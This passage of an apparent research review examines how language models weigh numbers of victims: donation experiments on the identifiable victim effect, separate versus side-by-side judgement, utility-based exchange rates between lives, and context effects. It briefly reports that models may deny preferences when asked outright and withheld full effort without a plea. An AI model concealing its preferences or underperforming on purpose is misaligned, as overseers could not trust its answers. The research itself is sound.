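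The lesson's result is also statistically the weakest of the three interactions. If each model gave one fixed answer per text at each temperature, as the models seem to have done in Experiment 1, thirteen runs contain only two separate answers, and the test statistics shrink by a factor of 6.5. With that rough correction, the widening after the lesson is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.26), but the differences between the reasoning instructions (p ≈ 0.01) and between the two sets of questions (p ≈ 0.02) remain significant.

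### Models trained to reason

Prompting models to reason increases the identifiable victim effect, but reasoning seems to have the opposite result in the basic test. GPT-5.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave less to named children than in response to statistics, whereas DeepSeek V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, gave more to the named children. Raiyan concludes that reasoning models invert the effect.

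The inversion depends heavily on temperature. At zero, it disappears in R1 and reverses in GPT-5.2. Even at 0.7, R1's gap is only 40 cents, which would be a total of two dollars across the five pairs if R1 gave one fixed answer to each of the five versions.

Other reasoning models don't fit the conclusion, because they favoured Rokia, the named child, over the statistics. GPT-OSS-120B, also from OpenAI, had the second-strongest preference for her among the sixteen models tested. Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave her more.

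Even the comparison between R1 and V3 can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns that reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts also differ in training data and objectives. Switching reasoning off within one model avoids this problem but can damage the model in other ways. In the same study, doing so lowered two small reasoning models' average accuracy on tests of social bias by more than ten percentage points.

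In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made both kinds of comparison for six other biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Seven models answered 30 management scenarios, each with and without the biasing detail. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, reasoning models scored 0.03 higher on average than their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that could be due to chance. R1 scored 0.275 and V3 0.249, so R1's training had not made it generally resistant to irrelevant details. Kraishan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, and they were no less biased with it on.

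Several of the biases in that study also ran opposite to the human direction. The most reliable reversal was in framing, where people take different risks depending on whether a choice mentions gains or losses. It appeared in every model, with or without reasoning. A preference for the statistics could likewise come from something other than GPT-5.2's reasoning.

Kraishan also counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that each model used for reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. R1 used 1,188 on average even when the limit was zero, because it has no way to turn reasoning off. R1 therefore reasoned even under the plain prompts in Experiment 6, and the step-by-step instruction could only redirect or lengthen that reasoning. The pooled figures of 0.15 and 0.41 combine models like R1 with others that may have written nothing before naming a sum.

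## Judging cases one at a time or side by side

In nearly all of these donation tests, each prompt contained only one appeal. A model that gives $3 to one child and $3 to eight in separate prompts might well give more to the eight if both cases appeared together. Human donors behaved roughly like this in a 2005 experiment, and comparison greatly changes how models rate sums of money. It is much less clear that comparison weakens a model's preference for a named victim. When the models Raiyan tested divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund, Rokia received nearly twice as much as the fund.

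### Why a number is hard to judge alone

Christopher Hsee's experiment with second-hand dictionaries illustrates the evaluability hypothesis, published in 1996. The hypothesis holds that an attribute affects a judgement only to the extent that the judge can tell a good value from a bad one. When people judge options separately, they therefore rely mostly on attributes that are easy to evaluate, like a torn cover. When they see the options together, they give more weight to attributes that are hard to evaluate, like the number of entries.

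Raiyan's prompts contain both kinds. A 42 percent drop in Zambia's maize production is hard to judge, because most readers don't know how much harvests normally vary and the prompt doesn't tell them. Rokia's weight of 28 pounds would be nearly as hard to judge, but her full story adds that this is far below what is healthy for a child her age.

Feelings also seem to matter more when people judge one case at a time. Kogut and Ritov describe a study in which people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers when they considered each cause separately, but the preference reversed when they considered both together. They presumably knew all along that cancer is serious but found the dolphins more moving.

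The two explanations make the same prediction about one child and a group, so an experiment that only compares separate with joint evaluation can't distinguish them. Their predictions would differ if an appeal gave readers a reference point without another victim to compare. For instance, an appeal for eight children could mention that most of the charity's appeals help one or two. Donations should then rise if readers had ignored the number only because they couldn't judge it, but change little if eight children move people no more than one child does.

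### One child or seven

Kogut and Ritov compared separate and joint evaluation with real money. Their 185 students had each just earned 20 shekels in another study and could give some of it towards treatment for sick children. The total cost of treatment was the same for one child as for a group of seven, and every child was shown with a name, an age and a photograph. Some students saw only the single child, some saw only the group, and the rest saw both cases side by side. Half of those who saw both could give to either or both, while the other half could give to only one.

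The single child was never one of the seven in the group. If the child had been, a gift to the group would have helped that child too, and students might have chosen the group just to avoid an obviously irrational answer.

| How students judged the cases | One child | Seven children | Total per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 9.50 shekels | 5.60 shekels | – |
| Together, free to split | 2.45 shekels | 3.04 shekels | 5.49 shekels |
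| Together, only one allowed | 2.29 shekels | 5.29 shekels | 7.58 shekels |

The preference for the single child disappeared once students saw both cases, but it reversed only when they had to choose between them. Among students who were free to split their donation, 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same amount to each case. Splitting equally let them avoid ranking sick children, which students who had to choose could not do.

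The students who saw both cases had eight children to help, but they gave less in total than those who saw only the single child. The lesson in *Sympathy and callousness* also made people less generous overall.

Kogut and Ritov write that all 62 students in the forced-choice condition chose to donate, 43 to the group and 19 to the single child, but a third of the 62 gave nothing. Judging by the percentages in their table, about 28 students gave money to the group and 14 gave it to the child. On either count, roughly twice as many students favored the group.

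A bigger problem is that the preference for the single child, known as the singularity effect, may not exist. Majumder and colleagues did not find it when people judged one case at a time, and if they are right, there is no preference for a side-by-side comparison to reverse. However, people may still favour the larger group when they see both. Erlandsson ran ten studies with 9,187 participants in total, using separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice. According to Majumder and colleagues' summary, the singularity effect did not appear in any of the three, but people clearly preferred to save the greater number of unidentified victims in joint evaluation and forced choice.

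The most reliable prediction from research on people is that a model should give more weight to the number of lives saved when it compares two equally expensive projects side by side than when it judges each one alone. It is less certain that people prefer identified victims and that comparison can remove this preference.

### GPT-3.5 and the company with a problem

An informal test from 2023 found a similar contrast in GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date. The prompt described a company with a problem that makes some percentage of its employees lose one day of work a week. The model had to suggest a reasonable percentage of revenue to spend on solving it, as a gut reaction without any reasoning.

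When the model got each question in a separate chat, the spending it suggested stopped rising once the problem affected more than 25 percent of the workforce. Each affected employee lost one day of a five-day week, so the company lost 5 percent of its working time if the problem affected a quarter of employees and 20 percent if it affected everyone, yet the model recommended the same spending for both. Its answers also hardly changed when the affected employees could not work at all, which makes the problem five times as large. Asking the model to explain its reasoning made its answers more erratic but did not make them proportionate to the size of the problem.

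When all the questions came in a single chat, the suggested spending rose with the size of the problem. The tester guessed that the model was keeping its answers consistent with one another. But the questions ran from the smallest problem to the largest, so the model may have been continuing a rising pattern. Asking them in random order would have helped to separate these explanations.

The test involved no victims, and the question didn't include the cost of the solution, which partly determines how much a company should spend. The test is useful mainly as an early sign that a model's insensitivity to scale can depend on whether it has seen other cases.

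### Rokia against the general fund

Raiyan's Experiment 4 applies the idea to the identifiable victim effect. The models saw Rokia's appeal, the famine statistics, or both together, and gave 3,903 usable answers. In separate prompts, they gave an average of $2.94 to Rokia and $2.78 in response to the statistics, a gap of 16 cents (d = 0.14). When they saw both together, they gave an average of $2.85, slightly less than for Rokia alone (d = 0.07).

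Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halves the effect, and recommends it to organisations that use models to allocate resources. But the two values of d measure different things. The value of 0.14 measures the difference between gifts to Rokia and gifts for the statistics, which is the identifiable victim effect. The value of 0.07 measures the difference between gifts to Rokia and gifts in response to a prompt that contains both appeals, so it doesn't show which appeal the model preferred when given both.

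The gap may halve simply because the models average their responses to Rokia and to the statistics. If a model gives $4 to Rokia alone, $2 for the statistics alone, and $3 when it sees both, the gap between Rokia alone and the combined prompt is $1. That is half the $2 gap between Rokia and the statistics, even though comparing them hasn't changed the model's preference. The midpoint of the real averages is $2.86, almost exactly what the models gave in the combined condition.

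Even the midpoint seems to be an artifact of combining results from two temperatures. The published averages for each temperature omit the combined condition, but its average can be calculated if the three conditions had about equal numbers of answers.

| Temperature | Rokia alone | Statistics alone | Both together (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16 | $2.82 | about $2.71 |
| 0.7 | $2.88 | $2.78 | about $2.90 |

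The combined prompt drew less than either appeal alone at temperature zero, and slightly more than either at 0.7. Neither pattern looks like a preference for Rokia that shrinks by half. The separate effect also fell from d = 0.31 at temperature zero to 0.09 at 0.7, where it was not statistically significant. If the models repeated their answers, as they seem to have done in Experiment 1, the same rough correction as before raises the p-value for the pooled separate effect from 0.001 to about 0.2.

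The combined condition also included a more direct test, in which each model divided $5 among Rokia, "a general fund addressing the broader food crisis affecting millions" and itself. On average, the models gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, and kept $1.31. Rokia received about two thirds of the money given away, $1.19 more than the fund. That difference was more than seven times the 16-cent gap in separate prompts.

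This result suggests that comparison strengthened the preference for Rokia, but the two gaps aren't strictly comparable either. In separate prompts, each appeal could receive up to $5 regardless of what the other received. When the two share a budget, even a slight preference could send most of the money to one. The split still rules out the claim that models stop favouring Rokia when the larger cause appears beside her.

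It still doesn't show that they favour her because she has a name, since the fund's description, like the famine statistics, contains no promise of a specific benefit. The comparison Kogut and Ritov gave students was better controlled, because both cases had the same illness, cost and kind of description.

The gap between the $2.47 and the $2.85 is also unexplained. According to the description of the method, the main measure in the combined condition is the amount given to Rokia, which should be $2.47. The $2.85 doesn't match the total for both causes either, which was $3.75. Raiyan calls the division of the $5 a "sub-task", so perhaps the models also answered the usual donation question about the combined appeal and $2.85 is the average of those answers. In that case, the $2.85 is a gift to both causes together.

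The analysis would still be flawed with $2.47. A model with no preference between the appeals might give $3 to each in separate prompts and split a shared $5 into two gifts of $2.50. Rokia would receive 50 cents less in the joint condition only because the two appeals shared the $5, but the planned measure would record this as a smaller identifiable victim effect.

The three average amounts in the split add up to $5.06, even though each answer had to total $5. Raiyan attributes the extra six cents to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent can add at most 1.5 cents. Either some answers didn't total $5 or the three averages come from different sets of answers.

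A better experiment would show both appeals in one prompt and let the model give each up to $5. The difference between the two gifts would then be on the same scale as the difference between gifts made in separate prompts. The appeals would also have to promise the same benefit per dollar.

### Ratings of money, alone and in a list

The clearest evidence that comparison changes models' judgements comes from a study of money. In October 2026, Marks and Vollberg reported how ten models rated winning or losing small sums, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the gambling version, the model rated how it would feel to win or lose a stated amount, between 20 pence and £12, if it picked the correct one of two shapes.

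Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, did this in three ways. They rated each outcome in its own prompt, rated one outcome at a time with all their earlier questions and answers in view, or rated the whole list of 40 outcomes in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants for each model and method, and fitted a power curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the rating of a £1 outcome, and the exponent ρ shows how quickly ratings grow with the amount. Ratings are proportional to the amount when ρ is 1 and don't depend on it when ρ is 0. A repeat of the experiment used percentage changes in the price of a stock that the model might own.

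| What the model could see | Exponent, gambling | Rating of a tenfold larger outcome | Exponent, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| Its earlier ratings as well | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All outcomes at once | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The third column is 10 raised to the power of the exponent. With an exponent of 0.2, winning £10 is rated only about 1.6 times as strong as winning £1, and with an exponent of 0.98, 9.5 times as strong. The same model's ratings can therefore appear almost insensitive to scale or almost proportional to it, depending on what else is in the prompt.

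The instructions for the full list told the models to treat each trial as "a separate, independent scenario". Their ratings still differed from those they gave in separate prompts, so the other trials on the list evidently affected the ratings.

The low exponents in separate prompts could partly be a ceiling effect. GPT-4o mini rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room for a larger win to score higher. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated a £1 win at about 25, and a £12 win would score only about 27 on its fitted curve. Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider or unlimited scale, so it is unclear how much of the flatness comes from the scale's limits.

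The ratings are probably flat because the models have difficulty choosing what rating a £12 win deserves. Any of them can work out that £12 is more than £1, but they may have no stable way to translate a number into a rating or a donation. This differs somewhat from Hsee's dictionaries, where people didn't know how many entries to expect.

A list solves that problem by providing a local scale. When Kimi K2.5 saw one outcome at a time, its curve for wins put £1 at about 18 and £12 at about 30. When it saw the whole list, the curve put £1 at about 5 and £12, the largest amount, at almost exactly 50. The model seems to have placed the largest amount at the top of the scale and spread out the others below it. If so, the ratings are proportional only within that list. Adding a £1,200 win would probably push the rating for £12 close to zero, though nobody has tested this.

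In 25 of its 30 runs with the full gambling list, GPT-5 nano copied the amounts as ratings, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. It did the same in 13 of 30 runs with stocks. Copying the amounts produces an exponent close to 1 without any judgment of how the outcomes would feel.

The full list is a weaker test of comparison because of copying and the new answer format. The condition with earlier ratings in view is better in this respect, because the model still answered one question at a time. The exponents also rose in that condition, but by less, and individual runs ranged from straight lines to curves that jumped suddenly and then stayed almost flat.

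Side-by-side comparison had a less consistent effect on another pattern. When gambles were presented in separate prompts, eight of the nine instruction-tuned models had a larger β for wins than for losses, whereas people in the same kind of task rate the two about equally. (A base model showed the same asymmetry in preliminary data.) The difference was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, at about 38 for winning £1 and 13 for losing £1. When the models saw the full list, the asymmetry disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5.

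The models also chose between a gamble and a sure amount, so every prompt contained at least two outcomes to compare. Five of the nine instruction-tuned models, including Gemini 3 Flash and both models in the table, took the gamble in at least 94 percent of cases when it was worth more on average and in at most 10 percent when it was worth less. Their choices reflected the size of the outcomes, even though their ratings had barely done so when they rated outcomes separately. Marks and Vollberg found no reliable evidence that the models' own ratings explained these choices better than the amounts of money did.

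### From pounds to people

These results weaken the inference that a model is insensitive to the number of victims if it gives the same amount to one child and to eight in separate prompts. The same kind of model can rate £1 and £10 almost alike and then choose between them correctly. Separate prompts show how a model responds to a case on its own, which matters if people will use it that way, but they are poor evidence of how it would choose between rescuing one child and rescuing eight.

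Nobody has run the experiment with lives, so the rest is conjecture. The comparison between separate and joint ratings covers only two models, which rated their own imagined winnings rather than benefits to other people. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest, while the numbers in Raiyan's Experiment 7 range from one victim to three million. A model might also refuse to rate lives on a scale, or give every rescue the maximum rating.

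Proportional ratings also aren't obviously better for money. People usually get less pleasure from each extra pound than from the last, so a model that rates £12 as exactly twelve times as good as £1 may predict human feelings badly. For lives, proportionality is the usual benchmark, so a shift towards it would be an improvement by that standard.

If ratings of rescues followed the exponent of 0.2 for separate judgements, saving 100 people would rate only 2.5 times as highly as saving one. With the exponent of 0.98 for joint judgements, it would rate about 91 times as highly. A test could ask a model to rate twenty rescue programmes that cost the same and differ only in how many people they save, first in separate prompts and then in one list. It should use several lists with different maximum numbers, to check whether the model rates saving 100 people lower when the list also includes a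 programme that saves 10,000.

Such a list would still be easier to judge than a choice between Rokia and the general fund, because Marks and Vollberg's outcomes differed only in their amount and in whether they were wins or losses. In a real comparison between charities, the story, the illness, the country and the cost influence the choice alongside the number of people. The test could therefore give half of the programmes a patient with a name and photograph, or just a name for models that read only text. If comparison mainly helps models use numbers, the names should matter less in the list than in separate prompts. If it makes every difference more noticeable, the names might matter more.

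### When comparison adds a bias

Evidence from models that grade other models' answers suggests that the second possibility is realistic. A grader can score each answer separately or pick the better of two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave answers irrelevant features that graders tend to like, such as a more assertive tone. The graders' preferences flipped in about 35 percent of cases when they compared pairs and in 9 percent when they scored answers separately.

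A child's story in one grant application could play the same role beside a table of infection rates in another, because comparison draws attention to numbers only if they stand out. An evaluator might score the two applications almost equally in separate prompts. Side by side, the story becomes the most obvious difference, and the evaluator may choose that application even though the story says little about how many people each project would help.

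Comparing cases side by side can also bias a model towards an option because of its position, which can't happen when each case is scored separately. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed models two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three models they compared, but it gave the same verdict both times in only 65 percent of cases, and when its verdict changed, it usually favoured the first answer. Current models may well be more consistent, though the small recent models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also favoured options because of their position.

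Order effects are harder to control in longer lists. A foundation can run every pair of applications in both orders and count only the preferences that stay the same. With forty applications in one prompt, it can't try every order, and each score may also depend on which other applications are in the batch. A project that saves 100 people could score highly on Monday and poorly on Tuesday because Tuesday's batch includes a national vaccination programme. Including the same few reference projects in every batch would make the scores easier to compare.

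Position could also have affected the split between Rokia and the fund. Kogut and Ritov varied which side of the page the single child appeared on and found no significant difference. In Raiyan's published prompt, Rokia comes before the general fund, and the request for her amount also comes first. Running the prompt again with the fund first would show how much of her $1.19 lead depends on that order.

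## How many lives equal how many: exchange rates from forced choices

Researchers can also infer how much a model values lives from forced choices instead of donations or ratings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models many choices between two outcomes, converted the choices into utilities, and calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model treats as equal to a given amount of another.

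Every question in this method is a side-by-side comparison, which seems to make numbers easy for models to use. They almost always rank saving more people of the same kind above saving fewer, which they often failed to do in the donation tests. The method is much worse at measuring how much more a model values the larger number, because that depends on a curve that Mazeika and colleagues chose in advance.

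### From choices to utilities

Each prompt describes two states of the world, labelled A and B, and the model must reply with one letter. The 500 outcomes in the main set range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they also swapped the order of the options. The result for each pair is therefore a frequency, such as 80 percent for one outcome.

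To explain these frequencies, they used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome fluctuates from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

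Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent, 1 into 84 percent and 2 into 98 percent. A fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies.

A single scale can describe a model's choices only if they are reasonably consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

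To study quantities, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that consist of N units of some good, such as N lives in a particular country. They then fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Because ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of one unit. The slope, a, determines how quickly utility rises with the number, and each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 × a.

### Ten lives, a hundred or a thousand

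If a model has a slope of 0.5 for lives saved and every variance is 1, the difference in utility between saving 10 and saving 100 people is 0.5 × ln(100/10), or about 1.15. Dividing by √2 gives 0.81, so the model chooses to save 100 people about 79 percent of the time. It chooses 1,000 over 100 equally often, because only the ratio matters. The table compares this with a model whose utility rises by 0.01 for every life.

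| Choice | Extra lives | Larger number chosen, log curve | Larger number chosen, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 100 | 90 | 79% | 74% |
| 100 or 1,000 | 900 | 79% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 or 1,090 | 90 | 51% | 74% |

A log curve never stops rising, so a model with one always assigns a higher value to saving more people, even when the numbers are large. If the slope were 2 instead of 0.5, the model would choose the larger number 99.9 percent of the time in both of the first two rows, and its curve would still be logarithmic.

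If a model always picks the larger number, its choices don't reveal the shape of its utility curve, because any rising curve predicts them. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences determine a utility function only up to changes that preserve the order. The spacing between utilities can be inferred only from inconsistent answers and from comparisons with other goods.

The 51 percent in the last row is probably a poor prediction, because the formula treats the fluctuations of the two utilities as independent. That is plausible for a kayak and a carbon tax, but anything that makes saving 1,000 people seem better should also make saving 1,090 seem better. A model that can compare the two numbers should therefore choose 1,090 much more often than 51 percent of the time.

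### Where the curve changes a decision

The shape of the curve matters when a model faces a gamble. On a log curve, an even chance of saving 1 person or 1,000 is worth the same as saving 32 people for certain, because the square root of 1,000 is about 32. A model that maximises expected utility would save 40 people for certain rather than take this gamble, even though the gamble saves about 500 on average. If the curve were a straight line, the model would take the gamble.

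The log curve fails if the gamble might save nobody. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a model that followed the curve exactly would save one person for certain rather than accept a 99 percent chance of saving a million.

Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its results, which is some evidence that the spacing of utilities is meaningful. But the published error is an average over many gambles, so it doesn't confirm that a model would choose the 40 certain rescues.

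The curve also matters in trades between different goods. Suppose a model has $1 million to divide between two countries, and saving a life costs $10,000 in one and $20,000 in the other. If the two log curves have the same slope and their utilities add up, an even split gives the highest total utility, and it saves 50 people in the first country and 25 in the second. Spending everything in the first would save 100. A model could make this mistake even if it always preferred 100 rescues to 75 within a single country.

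### How a curve becomes an exchange rate

If two goods, X and Y, have the same slope, N units of X are worth as much as M units of Y when a ln N + b_X = a ln M + b_Y. Rearranging gives the exchange rate:

N / M = exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

In the best-known result, GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. If the slope were 0.5 and the variances 1, it would choose one life in Japan over one in the United States about 79 percent of the time.

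The rate depends heavily on the slope. If the slope were 0.25, the same preference between one Japanese and one American life would produce a rate of 100 to 1. A model that responds weakly to the number of lives therefore gets extreme exchange rates, because it takes many extra lives to offset even a mild preference between countries. Part of what looks like unequal valuation of people could be scope insensitivity.

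If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 and the same b, 10 units of the first good equal about 18 of the second, but 1,000 equal about 5,600.

The forced choice may also create differences that a model would not otherwise express. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that the question's format largely creates the answers.

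That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because "No preference" is also the socially safe answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had warned that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. Unequal numbers would be a better test. If GPT-4o only uses nationality to break ties, it should drop the preference when one option saves two people and the other saves one. If it values the lives at ten to one, it should still choose the one Japanese life, even with a neutral option available.

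Forced choices also make indifference hard to measure because models with no clear preference often pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tends to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks B. Mazeika and colleagues average the results from both orders of the options, which turns this habit into a 50–50 split that they interpret as indifference. In support, they show that averaging helps the fitted utilities predict other choices. But averaging would also help if the model had ignored the options. If a model always answered A when choosing between 100 lives and 1,000, the method would record indifference to the other 900 people, even though the model might have failed to compare the numbers.

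### Is the curve really logarithmic?

Mazeika and colleagues assumed the log form more than they tested it. They write that it often fits very well, but the close fit they show for GPT-4o is for amounts of wellbeing for different individuals rather than numbers of lives. They also excluded any good for which the mean squared error exceeded 0.05, so the remaining exchange rates come only from goods the curve fits.

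They report no alternative curve for quantities. The omission is curious because elsewhere in the paper they fit two curves to the way models discount delayed payments, and show that a hyperbolic curve describes GPT-4o much better than an exponential one. A similar comparison for lives would be easy to run. Going from 10 to 100 lives adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10 on a log curve, but more than three times as much on a square-root curve. A power curve with an exponent of 0.1 would be harder to rule out, since the second step adds only 26 percent more utility than the first.

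Some later results suggest that the log curve can be wrong in the other direction, by rising too fast. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The outcomes included saving people of different religions or nationalities and saving animals of different species, in numbers such as 1, 2, 60 and 1,000. They published each model's three highest and three lowest utilities in each category.

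Qwen3.6 Plus's three lowest scores among the animals were all for saving cockroaches, at −2.49 for one, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for 60. The score rose about half as much from two to 60 as it did from one to two, whereas on a log curve it would have risen about five times as much.

The ranking of Qwen3.5 9B suggests the same pattern for human lives. Saving two humans had a utility of 2.27 and saving 60 had 2.91, so a log curve through these points predicts about 2.14 for saving one. But saving 60 orcas ranked third with 1.95, so saving one human must have scored lower than that, if it was among the options. In both cases, the second individual added more utility than a log curve predicts, and the next 58 added less. These are only two examples, and they come from the ends of the rankings, where an outcome wins or loses nearly every comparison and its exact utility is hard to estimate. Still,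 they are a reason to fit several curves before calculating exchange rates.

### When fewer outrank more

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether utility rose with the number saved within each religion, nationality and species. The average rank correlation was 0.9998, where 1 means a perfect match. For animals and countries, it was 1.0000 in every model. For religions, the highest for any model was 0.9999, so each model must have had at least one pair of numbers tied or in the wrong order. Zhou and Ackerman don't list these cases.

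The top three animal outcomes published for DeepSeek V3.2 are saving 60 humans, 60 giraffes and one human. Saving two humans is missing, although it appears near the top for several other models. Either the option was probably absent from DeepSeek's set or the published list contains a mistake, because ranking two humans below one would contradict the perfect correlation for its animals.

Smaller numbers outrank larger ones much more often when the two outcomes involve different species. MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked one human above 60 of any other animal. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, ranked 60 giant pandas and 60 African elephants above any smaller number of humans on its list.

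In MiMo's ranking, saving one cockroach had a utility of −2.03, saving one human 2.17 and saving 60 humans 2.69. The difference between a cockroach and a human was about eight times the difference between one human and 60. The smaller difference may reflect the outcomes being compared rather than severe scope insensitivity. The utilities come from choices against a list made up mostly of animals, and no animal outcome falls between one human and 60 that would help measure the distance between them.

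Among nationalities, the number of people saved mattered more. For all seven models, the three outcomes ranked highest each saved 60 people, and the three ranked lowest each saved one. Models responded more clearly to numbers here than in the donation tests, where they usually saw one appeal at a time and could give at most $5.

### The same choice inside a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same under changes that left the model's task unaltered: translating the questions, introducing typing errors, changing the option labels and placing unrelated programming text before the question.

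Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested that directly. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models compared every pair in both orders, ten times per order, and could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice.

The overall order of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving a life generally ranked above receiving money, which ranked above being in debt. Individual outcomes moved more, and about 61 percent of them changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing a single death in each of six world regions, out of seven. It did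 so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also report large shifts in exchange rates between contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against a human life, the highest rate was 1.89 times the lowest.

Trhlik and colleagues calculate their exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's, which gives a different quantity from the rates in *Utility Engineering*. Every outcome about human life involves a single death or a single year of healthy life, so there is no curve for the number of lives from which to calculate how many lives equal how many.

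Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts, but a ratio of utilities equals a ratio of dollar values only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, and each tenfold increase in the amount adds 0.5. If saving a life has a utility of 1.5 in one context and 2 in another, it is worth $10 million in the first and $100 million in the second. Its utility relative to that of $1 million rises by a third, while its dollar value rises tenfold.

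Part of the reported shift may also be noise. The shift is the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest, so noise would push it above 1 even if context had no effect, and it can be very large when an outcome's value is close to zero. In Mistral Small 4, one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155. Trhlik and colleagues measured the effect of rewording and temperature only on a separate task, in which models ranked countries, so the noise in the exchange rates is unknown. Reasoning also contributed, since Qwen3 30B's median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it had to choose without reasoning first.

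The criticism is still right in direction. An exchange rate can change a lot even with a correlation of 0.96 across all outcomes, because the rate depends exponentially on the difference between two utilities. With a slope of 0.5, a change of 0.35 in that difference doubles the rate, and 0.35 is small compared with the range of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, roughly −3 to 3. Anyone who quotes a rate of ten lives to one should therefore also state which task the model was doing.

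### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A utility might describe how a model answers A-or-B questions without influencing anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues offered some evidence against this by asking open questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. But the models were still choosing between outcomes, even without lettered options.

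Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models produce better work when it could lead to an outcome they prefer. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other models then judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome.

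| Comparison | Entries expected to be better | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | With the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| No outcome or a harmful one | No outcome | 59.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

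A plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were not doing their best without it. The preferred outcomes also produced no better work than the prompt without that plea. These results count against the explanation that a conscientious writer might do its best for either outcome because, in three of the four categories, even the less preferred one saved some person or animal.

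The models may not have taken the promise seriously, and that possibility is harder to dismiss. The prompt told them not to mention the sponsor and to focus only on the topic, which may have encouraged them to treat the lives at stake as background. They didn't ignore the promise entirely, since harmful outcomes made their work worse. But training to avoid assisting with harm could explain that without any weighing of utilities. The judging was also fairly coarse. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons in the main test ended in a tie, and the win rates exclude ties.

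The experiment therefore undermines the idea that a high utility works like a desire, at least in writing tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would use the same preferences when asked to choose. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The advice matters more than task performance to a foundation that asks a model which programme to fund.

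## Whom to save: numbers in trolley and driverless-car dilemmas

Trolley and driverless-car dilemmas are also forced choices, but here some people have to die for others to live. When a car must hit one of two groups, capable models almost always save the larger one, and do so more consistently than people do. But models often let five people die if saving them means killing one person directly. Neither result measures how fast a model's concern grows with the number of lives.

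### Two groups and a car without brakes

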